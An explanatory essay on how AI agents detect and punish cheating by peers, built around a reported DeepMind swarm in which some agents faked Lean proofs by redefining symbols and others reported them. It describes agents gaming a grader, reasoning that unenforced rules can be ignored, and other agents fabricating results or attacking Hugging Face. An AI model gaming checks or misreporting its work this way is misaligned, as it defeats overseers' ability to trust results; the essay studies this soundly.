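# How AI agents detect and punish cheating by other agents, and why enforcement fails

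## What does it take for AI agents to enforce a rule on each other?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Most agents today are built around a language model, the kind of program that ChatGPT runs on. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes the basic design, in which a developer connects a language model to tools and runs it in a loop. The model reads the situation, picks an action such as running code, opening a file, or sending a message, reads the result, and picks again. Developers also run many agents at once in a shared environment, and a large group of this kind is called a swarm.

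Agents that share an environment can break rules at one another's expense, and other agents can notice. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, some of Google DeepMind's 100 research agents cheated on a set of mathematics problems while others complained through a channel that nobody was monitoring. Building agents that don't cheat individually may not be enough, because a group can lack the safety properties that each of its members has. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes this point about current testing methods. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) had already listed norms, and incentives that agents set for their peers, as directions for research.

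A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule, such as lost credit, a fine or removal. The governing system is the software and the people that set the rules, judge the results and can impose sanctions.

### Rewards, graders and cheating

Reward is the score an agent receives for what it does. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, built a simulated social network in which marketing agents compete for attention, and each agent's reward is the number of votes its posts get from simulated users. When a task has a right answer, the score usually comes from a grader, an automatic check that decides whether the work counts as correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes several kinds of grader, including a few lines of code that run a test or look for a phrase, and a second language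 model that compares the work with a list of criteria. Code is fast and cheap, but it checks exactly what its author wrote, which may differ from what the author intended.

Specification gaming means meeting the literal test for success while defeating its purpose. Suppose a grader checks whether an agent booked a flight by searching the conversation for the sentence "Your flight has been booked." The agent can pass by printing that sentence without booking anything. Anthropic uses a flight-booking agent to distinguish what an agent writes from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. Researchers also use the term reward hacking, which Ye and Steinhardt describe as exploiting a stand-in for the real objective while failing the objective itself.

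A mismatch between a test and its purpose doesn't always mean cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result. So anyone who wants to punish specification gaming has to judge what the rule was for, and honest judges can disagree about that.

### Learning from a penalty and reading about one

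A penalty's effect on an agent depends on how the agent changes with experience. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its context, which is the text in front of it, including instructions, messages and the results of its latest actions. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) writes this as π<sub>θ</sub>(· | c), the model's probabilities for its next action given weights θ and context c. Experience can change what the model does by changing θ or c.

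*Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Herrmann and Abel, 2025) defines multi-agent reinforcement learning as finding optimal decision policies, or ways of choosing actions, for two or more agents in a shared environment. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained agents this way in simulated worlds where any agent could punish another within range by zapping it. In this kind of training, the algorithm adjusts an agent's weights so that whatever tends to bring on the punishment becomes a little less likely. Over many repetitions the behaviour fades, without anyone having to describe the rule to the agent.

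By contrast, most language-model agents are deployed with frozen weights because retraining is costly and complicated, so they can adapt only through the prompt, the context or a stored memory, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a fairly small model 109 tasks in coding, databases and simulated laboratory work. With frozen weights and no record of earlier attempts, it succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. The best method of keeping earlier attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it only to 51.6%. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks once it had a memory of verdicts and corrections. Both experiments show that input alone can considerably improve an agent's work, but neither tested how an agent responds to a fine.

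An agent with frozen weights can respond to a penalty only if it reads about it. If the organisers deduct points in a database that the agent never sees, the agent carries on as before. If the agent reads a notice that later drops out of its context, the effect probably disappears too. This could happen in Ye and Steinhardt's fifteen-round simulation, where agents kept only the five most recent rounds. A single message can change behaviour at once, including the behaviour of agents that only saw another agent penalised. If the organisers remove an agent, it can do no further harm, whether or not it has any record of why it was removed.

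Many of the recent cases involve agents like these, whose weights are frozen. Google DeepMind's agents ran on an existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and according to The Next Web they passed on their findings through messages, notes and a shared library. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what Gusev and Bernal Neira call internal cybersecurity tests, and tests ordinarily don't change a model's weights.

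Journalists and researchers nevertheless tend to describe such agents in reinforcement learning terms. Ye and Steinhardt write of each agent's "policy" and "reward", although the agent receives its reward as text, along with an instruction to improve. They retrained some agents before the simulation to produce bad actors, but none during it. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a method that never updates the model's weights. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) criticizes much work on groups of language models for borrowing the terms of older multi-agent research without its principles. It adds that developers train most of these models in isolation to answer users, not to deal with one another.

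The vocabulary matters because "the agents learned that cheating works" could mean that training changed their weights, or only that they read a message an hour ago. In the second case, an operator can remove the lesson by clearing the context and any stored notes. If the weights changed, the operator has to retrain the model or restore an earlier copy. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because Mirtaheri and colleagues cite recent systems that keep updating their weights after deployment.

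### From violation to penalty

A runner in a city marathon takes the metro for eight kilometres and finishes third. Enforcing the rule against shortcuts takes six steps. Another runner notices him on the train platform. She takes a photo that includes his race number, which shows who he is. She tells the referee, who has the authority to act. The referee compares the photo with the timing records and decides that he cheated. The organisers penalise him by striking him from the results and banning him for a year. Finally, they undo the damage by giving the medal and the prize money to the runner who came fourth.

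A violation goes unpunished if any step before the last one fails, however well the others work. If nobody looks, the cheating goes unnoticed. If the photo shows a red shirt but no number, nobody can tell who cheated. The witness may write to an address that nobody reads, or the referee may read her message and never rule on it. If the ruling never reaches the person who keeps the results, the cheat stays third. If only the last step fails, the cheat is punished but the fourth-placed runner still gets nothing.

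The success rates of the steps also multiply. If each of the five steps up to and including the penalty works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a penalty follows in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). If each works 70% of the time, a penalty follows in about 17%.

To notice cheating, an AI agent must read another's work closely enough to see the trick, which takes time it could have spent on its own task. Software that logs every action can help show who cheated, but La Malfa and colleagues warn that a language model overseeing others may have trouble working out which of them did what. Reporting the cheating requires a reporting channel, which is a route for bringing violations to the governing system, and an agent that uses it. A whistleblower is an agent that refuses to cheat and reports or publicises cheating by others.

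Ye and Steinhardt's simplest mechanism removes an agent as soon as another agent reports it, without first checking whether the report is true, and sets all its later rewards to zero. This makes punishment fast but gives agents no protection against false reports. Undoing the damage from cheating may be even harder when agents change their behavior based on what they read, because deleting a fraudulent answer from a shared folder does not remove it from the contexts and notes of agents that have already read it.

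Agents can also punish each other directly, without going through an authority. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to honking at a bad driver. You can sanction anyone within earshot, and the honk works because all drivers understand it as a reproach. It takes only a second, but it doesn't compensate whoever the bad driving harmed.

### Deterrence and the cost of punishing

Enforcement can have much of its effect before anyone breaks a rule. Economists study this with the public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everybody. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) cites experiments by Fehr and Gächter in which the prospect of punishment alone immediately raised players' average contributions.

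How well a penalty deters cheating depends on its size and on how likely it is to be imposed. Suppose cheating brings 100 points and the fine is 500. If one cheat in ten is fined, the average loss is 50 points, so agents still gain by cheating. If one in three is fined, the average loss is about 167 points, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. A fine of 20 points fails even if it is imposed every time, because the cheat still keeps 80. A penalty that only cancels the gain does little to deter an agent that could not have earned the points honestly, because an agent that is caught ends up with the score it would have had anyway. Graduated sanctions start small and grow with repeated violations, so they can punish habitual cheating heavily without being as harsh on a single mistake.

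Language-model agents do not reliably make this kind of calculation, and Ye and Steinhardt point out that classical assumptions of rationality break down for them. Still, an agent with frozen weights can estimate the chance of punishment only from what it reads, namely the threats in its instructions and what it can see happening to other agents, and these can conflict.

A free rider enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. Punishing free riders is one way to keep the benefit going, but punishment takes effort, and everyone gains from it, including those who made no effort. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) explains that punishment therefore becomes a public good on which others can free-ride in turn. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which each agent would rather leave the punishing to others. Suppose that in a group of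 ten agents, catching a cheat takes 3 points from the agent that does it and gives 1 point to each of the ten. The group gains 7 points overall, but the agent that caught the cheat loses 2 points, while the other nine gain 1 point each.

In mathematical models where successful strategies spread, enforcement can disappear altogether for this reason. Players who cooperate but never punish do slightly better than players who do both, so they gradually replace them, and cheating then goes unpunished. According to *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012), this happens unless punishment has extra support, although it may not happen in a population where players deal only with their neighbours. The same paper examines a remedy in which players pay into a fund for punishment before the joint work starts, which makes it easy to see who hasn't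 paid. The fund lasted only if those who hadn't paid were punished too. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* notes that even when every cooperator pays, punishment is likely to fail if it costs more than the fines it imposes.

These models describe players with a few fixed strategies, but a developer can instruct a language-model agent to report violations, as Ye and Steinhardt did. Even so, auditing other agents leaves it less time for the task on which it is scored.

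## What happened in Google DeepMind's swarm of 100 research agents?

On 3 September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The Next Web reports that the team wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates on mathematics and had not set out to test whether the agents would cheat. As of mid-September, the paper had not been peer reviewed, according to Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026), a French summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

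### How the researchers set up the swarm

The team ran 100 copies of the same agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. tbreak, a technology site, reports that all had the same weights and core instructions. They differed in their personas, which were assigned at random and gave each agent a mathematical speciality, such as number theory or algebra. In the instructions, the team told the agents that they were leading researchers at a scientific conference and should cooperate and follow the rules. Each agent ran its code in its own isolated environment.

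The agents had to prove 71 mathematical statements written in Lean 4, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Lean checks that every step of a proof follows. Someone who trusts Lean can skip the proof but still has to read the theorem, because Lean only confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file.

The statements came from a collection called Formal Conjectures. They ranged from simple exercises and classical theorems to problems near the frontier of research. A few were questions that no mathematician had answered, so an honest agent should expect to fail on them. tbreak gives the example of whether every Fermat number is square-free. Fermat numbers have the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 (3, 5, 17, 257 and so on), and a number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it.

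The agents could post on a public board, send each other direct messages and read a shared library. When the grader accepted a submission, the platform copied the file into the library. Issue 472 of Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, also describes a private feedback channel for "bugs or grievances". The agents thought they were using it to contact the organisers, but the researchers read the messages only after the run had ended.

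The grader searched each submission for forbidden commands, confirmed that the agent had changed nothing outside the part it was allowed to edit, and ran Lean on the file. Kumari (2026) notes in *Can AI agents police each other?* that these checks did not establish that a proof proved the intended statement.

Every agent's instructions also forbade cheating. Proofs had to be "mathematically genuine", and the prompt included a warning that the system would detect any attempt to get round the checks and reject the submission with "zero credit". On the hardest conjectures, this was a mild threat even to an agent that believed it, because the penalty only cancelled the gain from cheating. The warning did not mention taking away credit an agent had already earned or barring it from further attempts.

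The scoring also turned the work into a race. Once the grader accepted a solution, the problem locked permanently, and no other agent could claim it. If an agent had worked on a proof for forty minutes and needed five more, that work would be wasted if another agent submitted anything that passed, real or fake. Each accepted fake proof therefore gave one agent undeserved credit and prevented the other ninety-nine from claiming the problem.

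### From 11:18 to 12:43

The run began at 11:18 UTC. By 12:15 the swarm had solved 37 of the 71 problems without cheating. These were probably the easier ones, since The Indian Express reports that the cheating began when agents reached harder conjectures.

At this point an agent named prover-theta was stuck because a bug in the software that extracted answers from submissions cut its answer short, so it found another way to pass the answer in. This may have been only a workaround, although tbreak reports that the agent recorded it as "elegant_answer_hack". Prover-theta then noticed that an agent could leave the text of a theorem untouched but redefine the symbols in it, so that a hard conjecture became trivially true. Lean would then correctly verify the proof of the trivial statement. Prover-theta saved the discovery in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs.

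The platform copied the agent's fake proofs into the library, as it did with every accepted file, so the agent did not need to tell anyone about them. Other agents browsing the library for good techniques found the fakes, worked out how they functioned and wrote the method into their own reference files. Agents later spread it further through direct messages.

By 12:43, about 27 minutes after the discovery, the grader had accepted fake proofs for all 34 remaining problems. Many were a single line of code, according to Le Fil IA, and one claimed to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem about polynomials. Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, but because solved problems were locked, they were able to end the conference for everyone.

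### Who cheated, who objected and who never noticed

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Nine were exploiters, which dismissed the ban and used the trick. Five were converts, which hesitated or refused at first but cheated later. Twenty-four were whistleblowers, which warned other agents, filed complaints or otherwise resisted. The remaining 62 never learned of the trick.

A post by skybrian on the discussion forum Tildes, *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, quotes a passage of the paper about these 62 agents. They were in the middle of long attempts at hard conjectures while others emptied the pool of problems. When they came back to submit a proof or ask for another problem, none were left. Some then kept asking for new problems in an endless loop, and others left the simulation because they assumed it was over.

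The Next Web's headline figure is that 14% of the agents cheated, but this is out of all 100 agents, including 62 that didn't know about the trick. Of the 38 that knew, 14 used it and 24 refused, so about 37% of the agents that could have cheated did. Nobody knows how many of the other 62 would have cheated if the problems had lasted longer. The 38 may not be typical, since an agent was more likely to discover the trick if it spent time in the library or had just lost a problem to a fake.

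The Next Web also concludes that the instruction not to cheat failed entirely. That seems too strong, because most of the agents that knew how to cheat declined to do it. They may have declined partly because of the instruction, or because of how Google trained Gemini. A run without the instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

The agents in all four groups were copies of one another, so the differences between them must have come from their random personas, from chance in how a language model produces text, and from what each agent had read and experienced by the time it faced the choice. The converts most clearly show the effect of what an agent had read and experienced, since they changed sides within minutes.

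### Why some honest agents began to cheat

Prover-mu held back at first because of the "zero credit" warning. Then it saw in the library that other agents had successfully submitted fakes. It wrote that the prompt, with its threats, "now appears to be a bluff", and that the automated judge seemed to be "nothing more than a simple compilation check". The passage that skybrian quotes ends with "I joined the race".

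Prover-mu had its facts right. According to the prompt, the system would detect and reject every fake, but the library was filling up with fakes that the system had accepted. Kumari reports that agents in this position began to treat the automated checks as the real rules and disregard the written ones. But the rule against fakes still applied even though nobody enforced it, and 24 agents followed it despite having much the same evidence.

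tbreak reports that prover-zeta recorded an "ethical dilemma" and then cheated faster as the problems ran out. The Next Web quotes an agent that had switched to cheating, probably prover-zeta, as writing "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" The agent had reason to hurry, because with ten problems left and one disappearing every 48 seconds, there would be nothing left to win after eight minutes.

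Prover-nu held out longer and tried to beat the cheats "with math alone". It gave up after cheats took problems it was working on. Clark quotes the paper's explanation that some agents repeatedly lost genuine proofs this way before they switched to cheating. These agents had tried honesty and lost every time to rivals who used a fraction of the effort.

These notes are the agents' own accounts, and the reason a language model gives for its behaviour may not be what caused it. The accounts are still plausible because each describes something true about the agent's situation. Fake proofs did go unpunished, the pool was emptying, and honest work was losing to one-line submissions.

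### What three of the whistleblowers did

Prover-beta read files in the library after losing a difficult problem. Another agent had apparently also asked it about some of the proofs there. Prover-beta worked out how the proofs cheated and sent direct messages to three other agents. "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" it wrote. It explained the trick and named prover-theta, prover-mu and prover-lambda among the agents that had used it. It added that the agent that had asked about the proofs could not follow the mathematics because "there is no math".

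Prover-beta's warning is a good audit report because it gives the method, names the culprits, and ends with prover-beta's next step, which was to complain to the organisers. It also helps to date the audit, since prover-mu, which had started out honest, was already cheating by the time prover-beta sent the warning.

Prover-beta then filed formal bug reports demanding that the organisers disqualify the cheats. Finally, it went on strike. It wrote in its research journal, a text file it kept for its own use, that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored the integrity of the conference.

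Prover-rho first built a test file in its own environment and confirmed that Lean would accept a fake proof, but did not submit it. The test gave Prover-rho its own evidence of the flaw, so it did not have to trust another agent's accusation. It then filed a bug report naming the method and posted a warning on the public board telling the other agents not to use it.

The Next Web and Kumari both mention prover-rho's public warning before its bug report, but a post quoted by Clark suggests that the report came first: "I've reported this bug to the organizers. This conference is a sham!" In the same post, prover-rho wrote that agents had already solved all the problems with the trick, so it is unlikely to have written the post much before 12:43. Prover-rho then saved a description of the flaw in its memory and left the simulation.

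It lost very little by leaving so late, because there was nothing left to prove. The other whistleblowers may also have given up almost nothing when they stopped to investigate, since an honest agent had little hope of solving many of the remaining problems, and cheats were claiming them within minutes anyway. This may explain why there was more auditing than the second-order free-rider problem would lead one to expect. The whistleblowers' behaviour would be stronger evidence of a willingness to enforce rules if they had walked away from problems they were about to solve.

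Prover-phi noticed that the proofs made no sense as mathematics. To explain why such problems were on the list, it claimed that "these open problems were intentionally injected to test for exploitation and alignment." (Alignment means whether an AI system does what its developers and users intend.) It formally demanded that the organisers strip the cheating agents of their credit and reopen the pool.

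The Next Web writes that prover-phi guessed correctly, but the same article says the researchers had no plan to test for cheating. The organisers included problems that nobody could solve, but apparently not to tempt agents to cheat. The guess matters even if it was wrong, because a model that thinks its developers are testing it may behave better than it would in ordinary work. Prover-phi's conduct is therefore weaker evidence than prover-beta's of what such agents would do in, say, a company's accounts department, although prover-beta may have had the same suspicion without writing it down.

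Other whistleblowers did similar things on a smaller scale. Some looked more closely at suspicious submissions, some told everyone on the board not to cheat, and some called on the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit. None of this stopped the cheating, because the agents could only complain and nobody was reading the complaints.

The researchers call the resistance emergent, meaning that it arose without outside instruction or intervention. This is true of the auditing, but the design did offer some encouragement. The paper, as quoted by skybrian, says the agents were given a tool for reporting bugs or grievances, so an agent that used it to complain about cheating was using it as intended. Le Fil IA instead describes the agents as diverting a bug-reporting tool to alert the human supervisors. The boycott is more surprising, because the agents had no tool for going on strike and nothing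 in the reported instructions suggested it.

### The repairs that agents proposed

Several agents sent the organisers technical proposals for fixing the grader. According to Clark, they included the whistleblowers prover-beta, prover-omicron and prover-rho, as well as prover-zeta and prover-iota, which had both cheated.

The agents asked for more than the quickest fix, which would have been to add another command to the list of forbidden ones, then only four entries long. According to Kumari, one proposal was to search the parsed code for redefined symbols. Parsing turns a program's text into the structure that the computer works with, and a redefinition is visible in that structure however it is worded. A keyword search can miss a command that nobody thought to list.

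Another proposal was to move the finished theorem into an isolated environment and compare its type, which in Lean is the statement it proves, with the intended specification. If an agent had redefined symbols, the comparison would show that it had proved something other than the conjecture. This seems the better of the two proposals because the organisers would not have to foresee how an agent will cheat. Both address the grader's weakness, which was that it compared the wording of theorems but not their meaning. Paglieri and his colleagues do not think better checking is enough, because agents can search for new gaps faster than people can close them.

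Agents that had cheated also explained how to stop the cheating. They may have wanted everyone to stop but been unwilling to stop alone, like a cyclist who takes drugs because his rivals do but would still vote for stricter testing. Prover-zeta's "ethical dilemma" fits this reading. Another possible explanation is that these agents suggested fixes out of something like habit, because developers train models like Gemini on a great deal of software work, where describing a bug and suggesting a patch is routine. Clark does not say whether they sent their proposals before or after they cheated, which might have helped to decide between the two explanations.

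### Whether it happened again

The times and percentages above come from what tbreak calls the first documented run. tbreak adds that, according to the paper, the split into cheats, converts and whistleblowers appeared again in independent runs. The Next Web also reports that the behaviour was reproduced, and concludes that the result was not a fluke. Neither outlet gives the number of further runs or the size of the groups in them. A swarm of this kind probably tends to produce both cheats and objectors, but the figure of 24% whistleblowers is much less certain because it comes from a single run.

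For estimating how often agents cheat or object, the run is closer to one observation than to a hundred, because the agents read the same library and wrote to each other, so one agent's actions could change what many others did. If prover-theta's answer had gone through the first time, it might not have looked for a way around the grader, and the other thirteen might have had nothing to copy. If nobody had asked prover-beta about the strange proofs, fewer agents might have heard that they were fake. All 100 agents also ran on the same model, and a swarm built on a different one could divide quite differently.

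## Why did the whistleblowers fail to stop the cheating?

The whistleblowers reported the cheats, but enforcement then failed because nobody ruled on their reports, took credit away from the cheats or reopened the problems.

### Complaints that nobody read in time

The researchers opened the feedback channel only after the run, but even a researcher who had watched it throughout might have been too late. The cheats claimed 34 problems in about 27 minutes. If the first clear complaint had arrived ten minutes after prover-theta's discovery, and a researcher had needed another fifteen to check it, the cheats would already have claimed about 31 of the 34 problems at their average pace.

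The delay did so much harm because each problem locked permanently. If the locks had been provisional, the organisers could have read the complaints later, cancelled the cheats' credit and reopened the problems, and the honest agents would have lost only some time. The platform could also have suspended all submissions as soon as a detailed complaint came in. That would have stopped the cheats within seconds, but it would also have let any agent halt everyone's work with a baseless complaint.

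Cheating also took far less effort than checking. An agent with the template could write a fake in one line, while an auditor had to read a proof closely enough to notice that a symbol no longer had its usual meaning. The auditors' disadvantage was greatest at the start. Once prover-beta understood the trick, a short program could have searched the whole library for redefined symbols, but nobody had the authority to act on the results.

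### What the agents had no power to do

Kumari reports that the agents could not remove fraudulent submissions, block another agent, reopen problems or impose penalties. They also had no built-in way to dispute another agent's claim to have solved a problem, according to a passage from the paper that Clark quotes.

Deleting fakes from the library would have cut off the main source of the trick, though not the copies in agents' own files. Only 14 agents cheated, so blocking them could also have worked, but only if it happened early. A right to dispute a proof might have been the most useful power, provided that a dispute lifted the lock. Honest agents could then have kept working on the problem while somebody reviewed the proof.

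Such disputes would have been unusually easy to settle, because anyone who opened the file could see the redefined symbol. The power to punish is more dangerous when the evidence is vaguer. AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which agents voted unanimously against an innocent agent.

Without any of these powers, prover-beta went on strike. A strike works by putting pressure on someone who needs the work and can grant the demand. The organisers could have granted the demand, but they didn't know about it. The strike affected only the other competitors, including the cheats, which had one fewer rival. An honest agent's only legitimate way to keep a problem from the cheats was to prove it, since locking the problem with a fake of its own would also have been cheating.

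A bigger protest would have met the same obstacle, because nobody was reading the channel where agents sent complaints. Prover-beta sent its warning to three agents, and prover-rho's public post came near the end, so neither did much to inform the 62 agents that never learned of the trick. If all 62 had known, they could have sent more complaints, but some would also have cheated. If they had split in the same proportions as the 38 agents that did know, about 23 more would have cheated and 39 more would have objected.

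The trick spread through the shared library, but the whistleblowers also found the fakes there. According to The Next Web, the paper argues that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. The paper also warns, as quoted in The Indian Express's *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, that agents without legitimate channels tend to set up unmonitored ones. A compromise would be to hold each accepted proof for a short review before copying it into the library, though this would slow the spread of good techniques as well as fakes.

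### When cheating stops paying

The threat in the prompt also failed. A simple calculation shows how much it would have had to change to work, using illustrative numbers rather than data from the run.

Let one solved problem be worth 1 point. An honest agent solves the problem with probability q, so honest work earns q points on average. A cheat escapes detection with probability 1 − p and gets 1 point. With probability p the organisers catch it, and it gets no credit and pays an extra penalty of s points. Cheating therefore earns, on average,

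(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−s) = 1 − p(1 + s).

Honest work is the better choice when q is greater than 1 − p(1 + s). Rearranged, this means that cheating stops paying when

p > (1 − q)/(1 + s).

If an honest agent has a 2% chance of proving a hard conjecture, q = 0.02. If a caught cheat loses only the credit, s = 0 and the organisers have to catch more than 98% of fakes. If the cheat also loses five points, s = 5 and they have to catch only about 16%. The table gives the detection rate the organisers must exceed for problems of different difficulty.

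| Chance of an honest solution (q) | Lost credit only (s = 0) | Extra penalty of 1 point | Extra penalty of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 5% | about 2% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | about 8% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 49% | about 16% |

Even a poor grader makes cheating pointless on easy problems, because an agent can usually earn the credit honestly. But if the only penalty is losing the credit, deterring cheating on very hard problems requires a nearly perfect grader. The cheating in the swarm started late, which fits this pattern, although an agent also had to discover the trick first.

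For the unsolved conjectures, q was close to zero. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) analyse tasks with no legitimate solution. They show that if stopping earns nothing and cheating has no downside except possibly losing the reward, cheating is never worse for the agent than stopping. They suggest giving agents credit for stopping as one way to change this.

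Suppose that, in the calculation above, an agent that honestly reports failure gets c points. The threshold becomes (1 − q)(1 − c)/(1 + s). With q = 0.02, c = 0.3 and no extra penalty, it falls from 98% to about 69%, which is still high for a grader to meet. Adding a five-point penalty lowers it to about 11%. However, giving credit for reporting failure might lead agents to do so without trying the task.

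The calculation assumes that an agent cares only about its average score, knows both p and s, and makes one attempt. It also assumes that honest work and cheating take equally long, and that the organisers never punish an honest agent by mistake. The assumption about time is false for the swarm, but correcting it raises the threshold only slightly. If an agent can submit forty fakes in the time that one honest attempt takes, the threshold rises from about 16.3% to 16.7% with a five-point penalty, and from 98% to 99.95% without the extra penalty.

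A more serious problem is that points may not matter to the agent at all. Gans and Holden note that a nominal sanction does not necessarily change how an agent ranks its options. A language model that reads "minus five points" may treat it as a disaster or ignore it, and only an experiment can show which. Removing the agent from the conference would have stopped its cheating either way.

### How the threat lost its force

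An agent responds to its own estimate of p. The prompt implied that p = 1, but every fake in the library was evidence against this.

Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for estimating a probability from a few observations. By this rule, an agent that starts with no idea of p and then sees n fakes go uncaught should estimate p at 1/(n + 2). After only five fakes, the estimate is 1/7, or about 14%. That is below the 16% threshold, so even a five-point penalty might have stopped deterring such an agent. An agent that trusted the prompt more would have needed more evidence.

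The library also gave agents a biased picture of how often fakes succeeded, because the platform copied only accepted submissions into it. If the grader had rejected nine fakes out of ten, agents browsing the library would have seen only the one it accepted. A public list of rejected fakes would have corrected this impression, if the grader had caught any.

Prover-mu's conclusion also went slightly beyond its evidence. It saw the grader accept the fakes, but it couldn't know that the organisers would never check them later and cancel the credit. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter cheating if the evidence survives, agents cannot find out in advance what the auditors will check, and the penalties are large enough. The library preserved the evidence, and with a penalty of 49 points, the formula puts the audit rate needed for deterrence at about 2%, so the organisers could have checked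 one proof in thirty after the run. But the agents would have had to believe the audits were coming even as they saw more and more fakes accepted.

### Did the agents lack tools or willingness?

Paglieri and his colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", tbreak reports. By normative capacity they mean, roughly, the ability to recognise and defend a norm. In their view, the agents had this ability but the platform gave them no way to use it.

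The part about institutional design is well supported, since prover-beta could not have deleted a fake or reopened a problem however determined it was. The agents also recognised the violation without help and explained it correctly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's warning that a group may lack the properties of its members applies here too, since having 24 conscientious agents did not make the swarm able to enforce a rule.

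The run is much weaker evidence on whether the agents could have defended the norm if they had had the means. Fourteen of the 38 agents that knew the trick used it, including five that had held back at first. None of the other 24 ever had to decide whom to punish, how severely, or what to do when an accused agent denied the charge. More generally, Anthropic observes that agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A swarm whose members police one another depends on that second kind of relationship. The paper could more safely conclude that the design was enough to make the whistleblowers fail, and leave open how well they would have done with a better design.

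### Would a better grader have been enough?

A sceptic could reply that someone should have fixed the flaw in the grader, which required no new institutions. The comparison of theorems that some agents proposed would have caught all the fakes that worked by redefining symbols, and the whistleblowers would have had nothing to report.

The sceptic is right about this particular trick, which exploited a known weak spot. *Distributed Autonomous Research Swarm*, unsorry's plan for a similar group of agents writing Lean proofs, lists "statement fidelity" as one of its two weakest points. The term apparently refers to whether a formal statement matches what its author intended.

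Paglieri and his colleagues reply that cheats find new gaps faster than people can patch them. This advantage grows with the size of the swarm. If each agent had a 1% chance of finding a gap during a run, independently of the others, 100 agents would find at least one about 63% of the time. The rest would then learn of it through a shared library. Prover-theta alone found two weaknesses in this grader.

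Professional evaluators also leave gaps in their tests. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, discovered that agents had found the solution to one of its security challenges in a configuration file, where someone had accidentally included it.

The argument about endless patching is much weaker for Lean than for most other work. Mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a proof, so comparing the finished theorem with the intended one prevents a whole family of tricks. Nobody can define a good market analysis or a fair refund that exactly, so a grader for those tasks will always miss something.

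Better checking and penalties also reinforce each other. With a five-point penalty, the grader in the illustration has to catch only about one fake in six, so developers who expect their graders to stay imperfect have a good reason to add penalties.

### Were the agents playing scientists, or suspecting a test?

The whistleblowers may have protested because the instructions gave them the role of scientists. Language models are trained on many stories about scientists who expose fraud, and "This conference is a sham!" sounds like a line from one of them. If the role produced the protest, the same model might stay quiet about cheating when it works as a sales assistant.

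The scientist role cannot explain everything, since the agents that cheated had it too. Casting an AI system as a scientist also doesn't reliably make it honest. NDTV reports that two automated research systems, including AI Scientist v2, fabricated results when experiments went badly. They also repeated an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. But these systems were misreporting their own work, and a model could do that and still object loudly to fraud by others, as people sometimes do. So the role may well have shaped how the agents protested, and perhaps how many did.

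Whistleblowers may also have behaved well because they thought the researchers were testing them. Prover-phi wrote down this suspicion, which raises an agent's estimate of p in the formula. An agent that expects a hidden examiner has a reason to complain even if it doesn't care about the rule. Yet prover-mu concluded from the same accepted fakes that nobody was enforcing anything. The accounts of the paper quote only prover-phi as suspecting a test, which is too little to explain 24 whistleblowers. The researchers could look into this without a new run by counting how many agents in each group mentioned a test before they chose a side, although this would miss suspicions that agents never wrote down.

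### A run that could tell these explanations apart

The most useful comparison would be between two new swarms on the same model, both with the original flawed grader, so that a better grader could not explain any difference between them. The instructions would describe the agents as contractors who earn money for each accepted file. The problems would be hard but known to be provable, unlike the impossible conjectures that made prover-phi suspicious. Only one swarm would have a way to dispute a proof and a referee that rules within a minute, reopens the problem and fines the cheat. The referee would look only at proofs that agents disputed, so enforcement would still depend on the agents.

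If objectors appeared in both swarms but stopped the cheating only in the one with tools, that would strongly support Paglieri and his colleagues. If hardly any objectors appeared in either, the scientist role or the suspicion of a test probably mattered a lot in the original run, and the researchers could restore one at a time to find out which. If agents had the tools but didn't use them, or used them against honest competitors, a lack of tools probably wasn't the only reason the original agents failed to stop the cheating.

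To test the sceptic's claim about the grader, the researchers would need a separate run in which they fix the known gaps, keep the competition for credit, and see whether the agents find a new gap. They would have to repeat each version of the experiment several times, because each run counts as roughly one observation.

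## Why did no agent raise the alarm in the Hugging Face attack?

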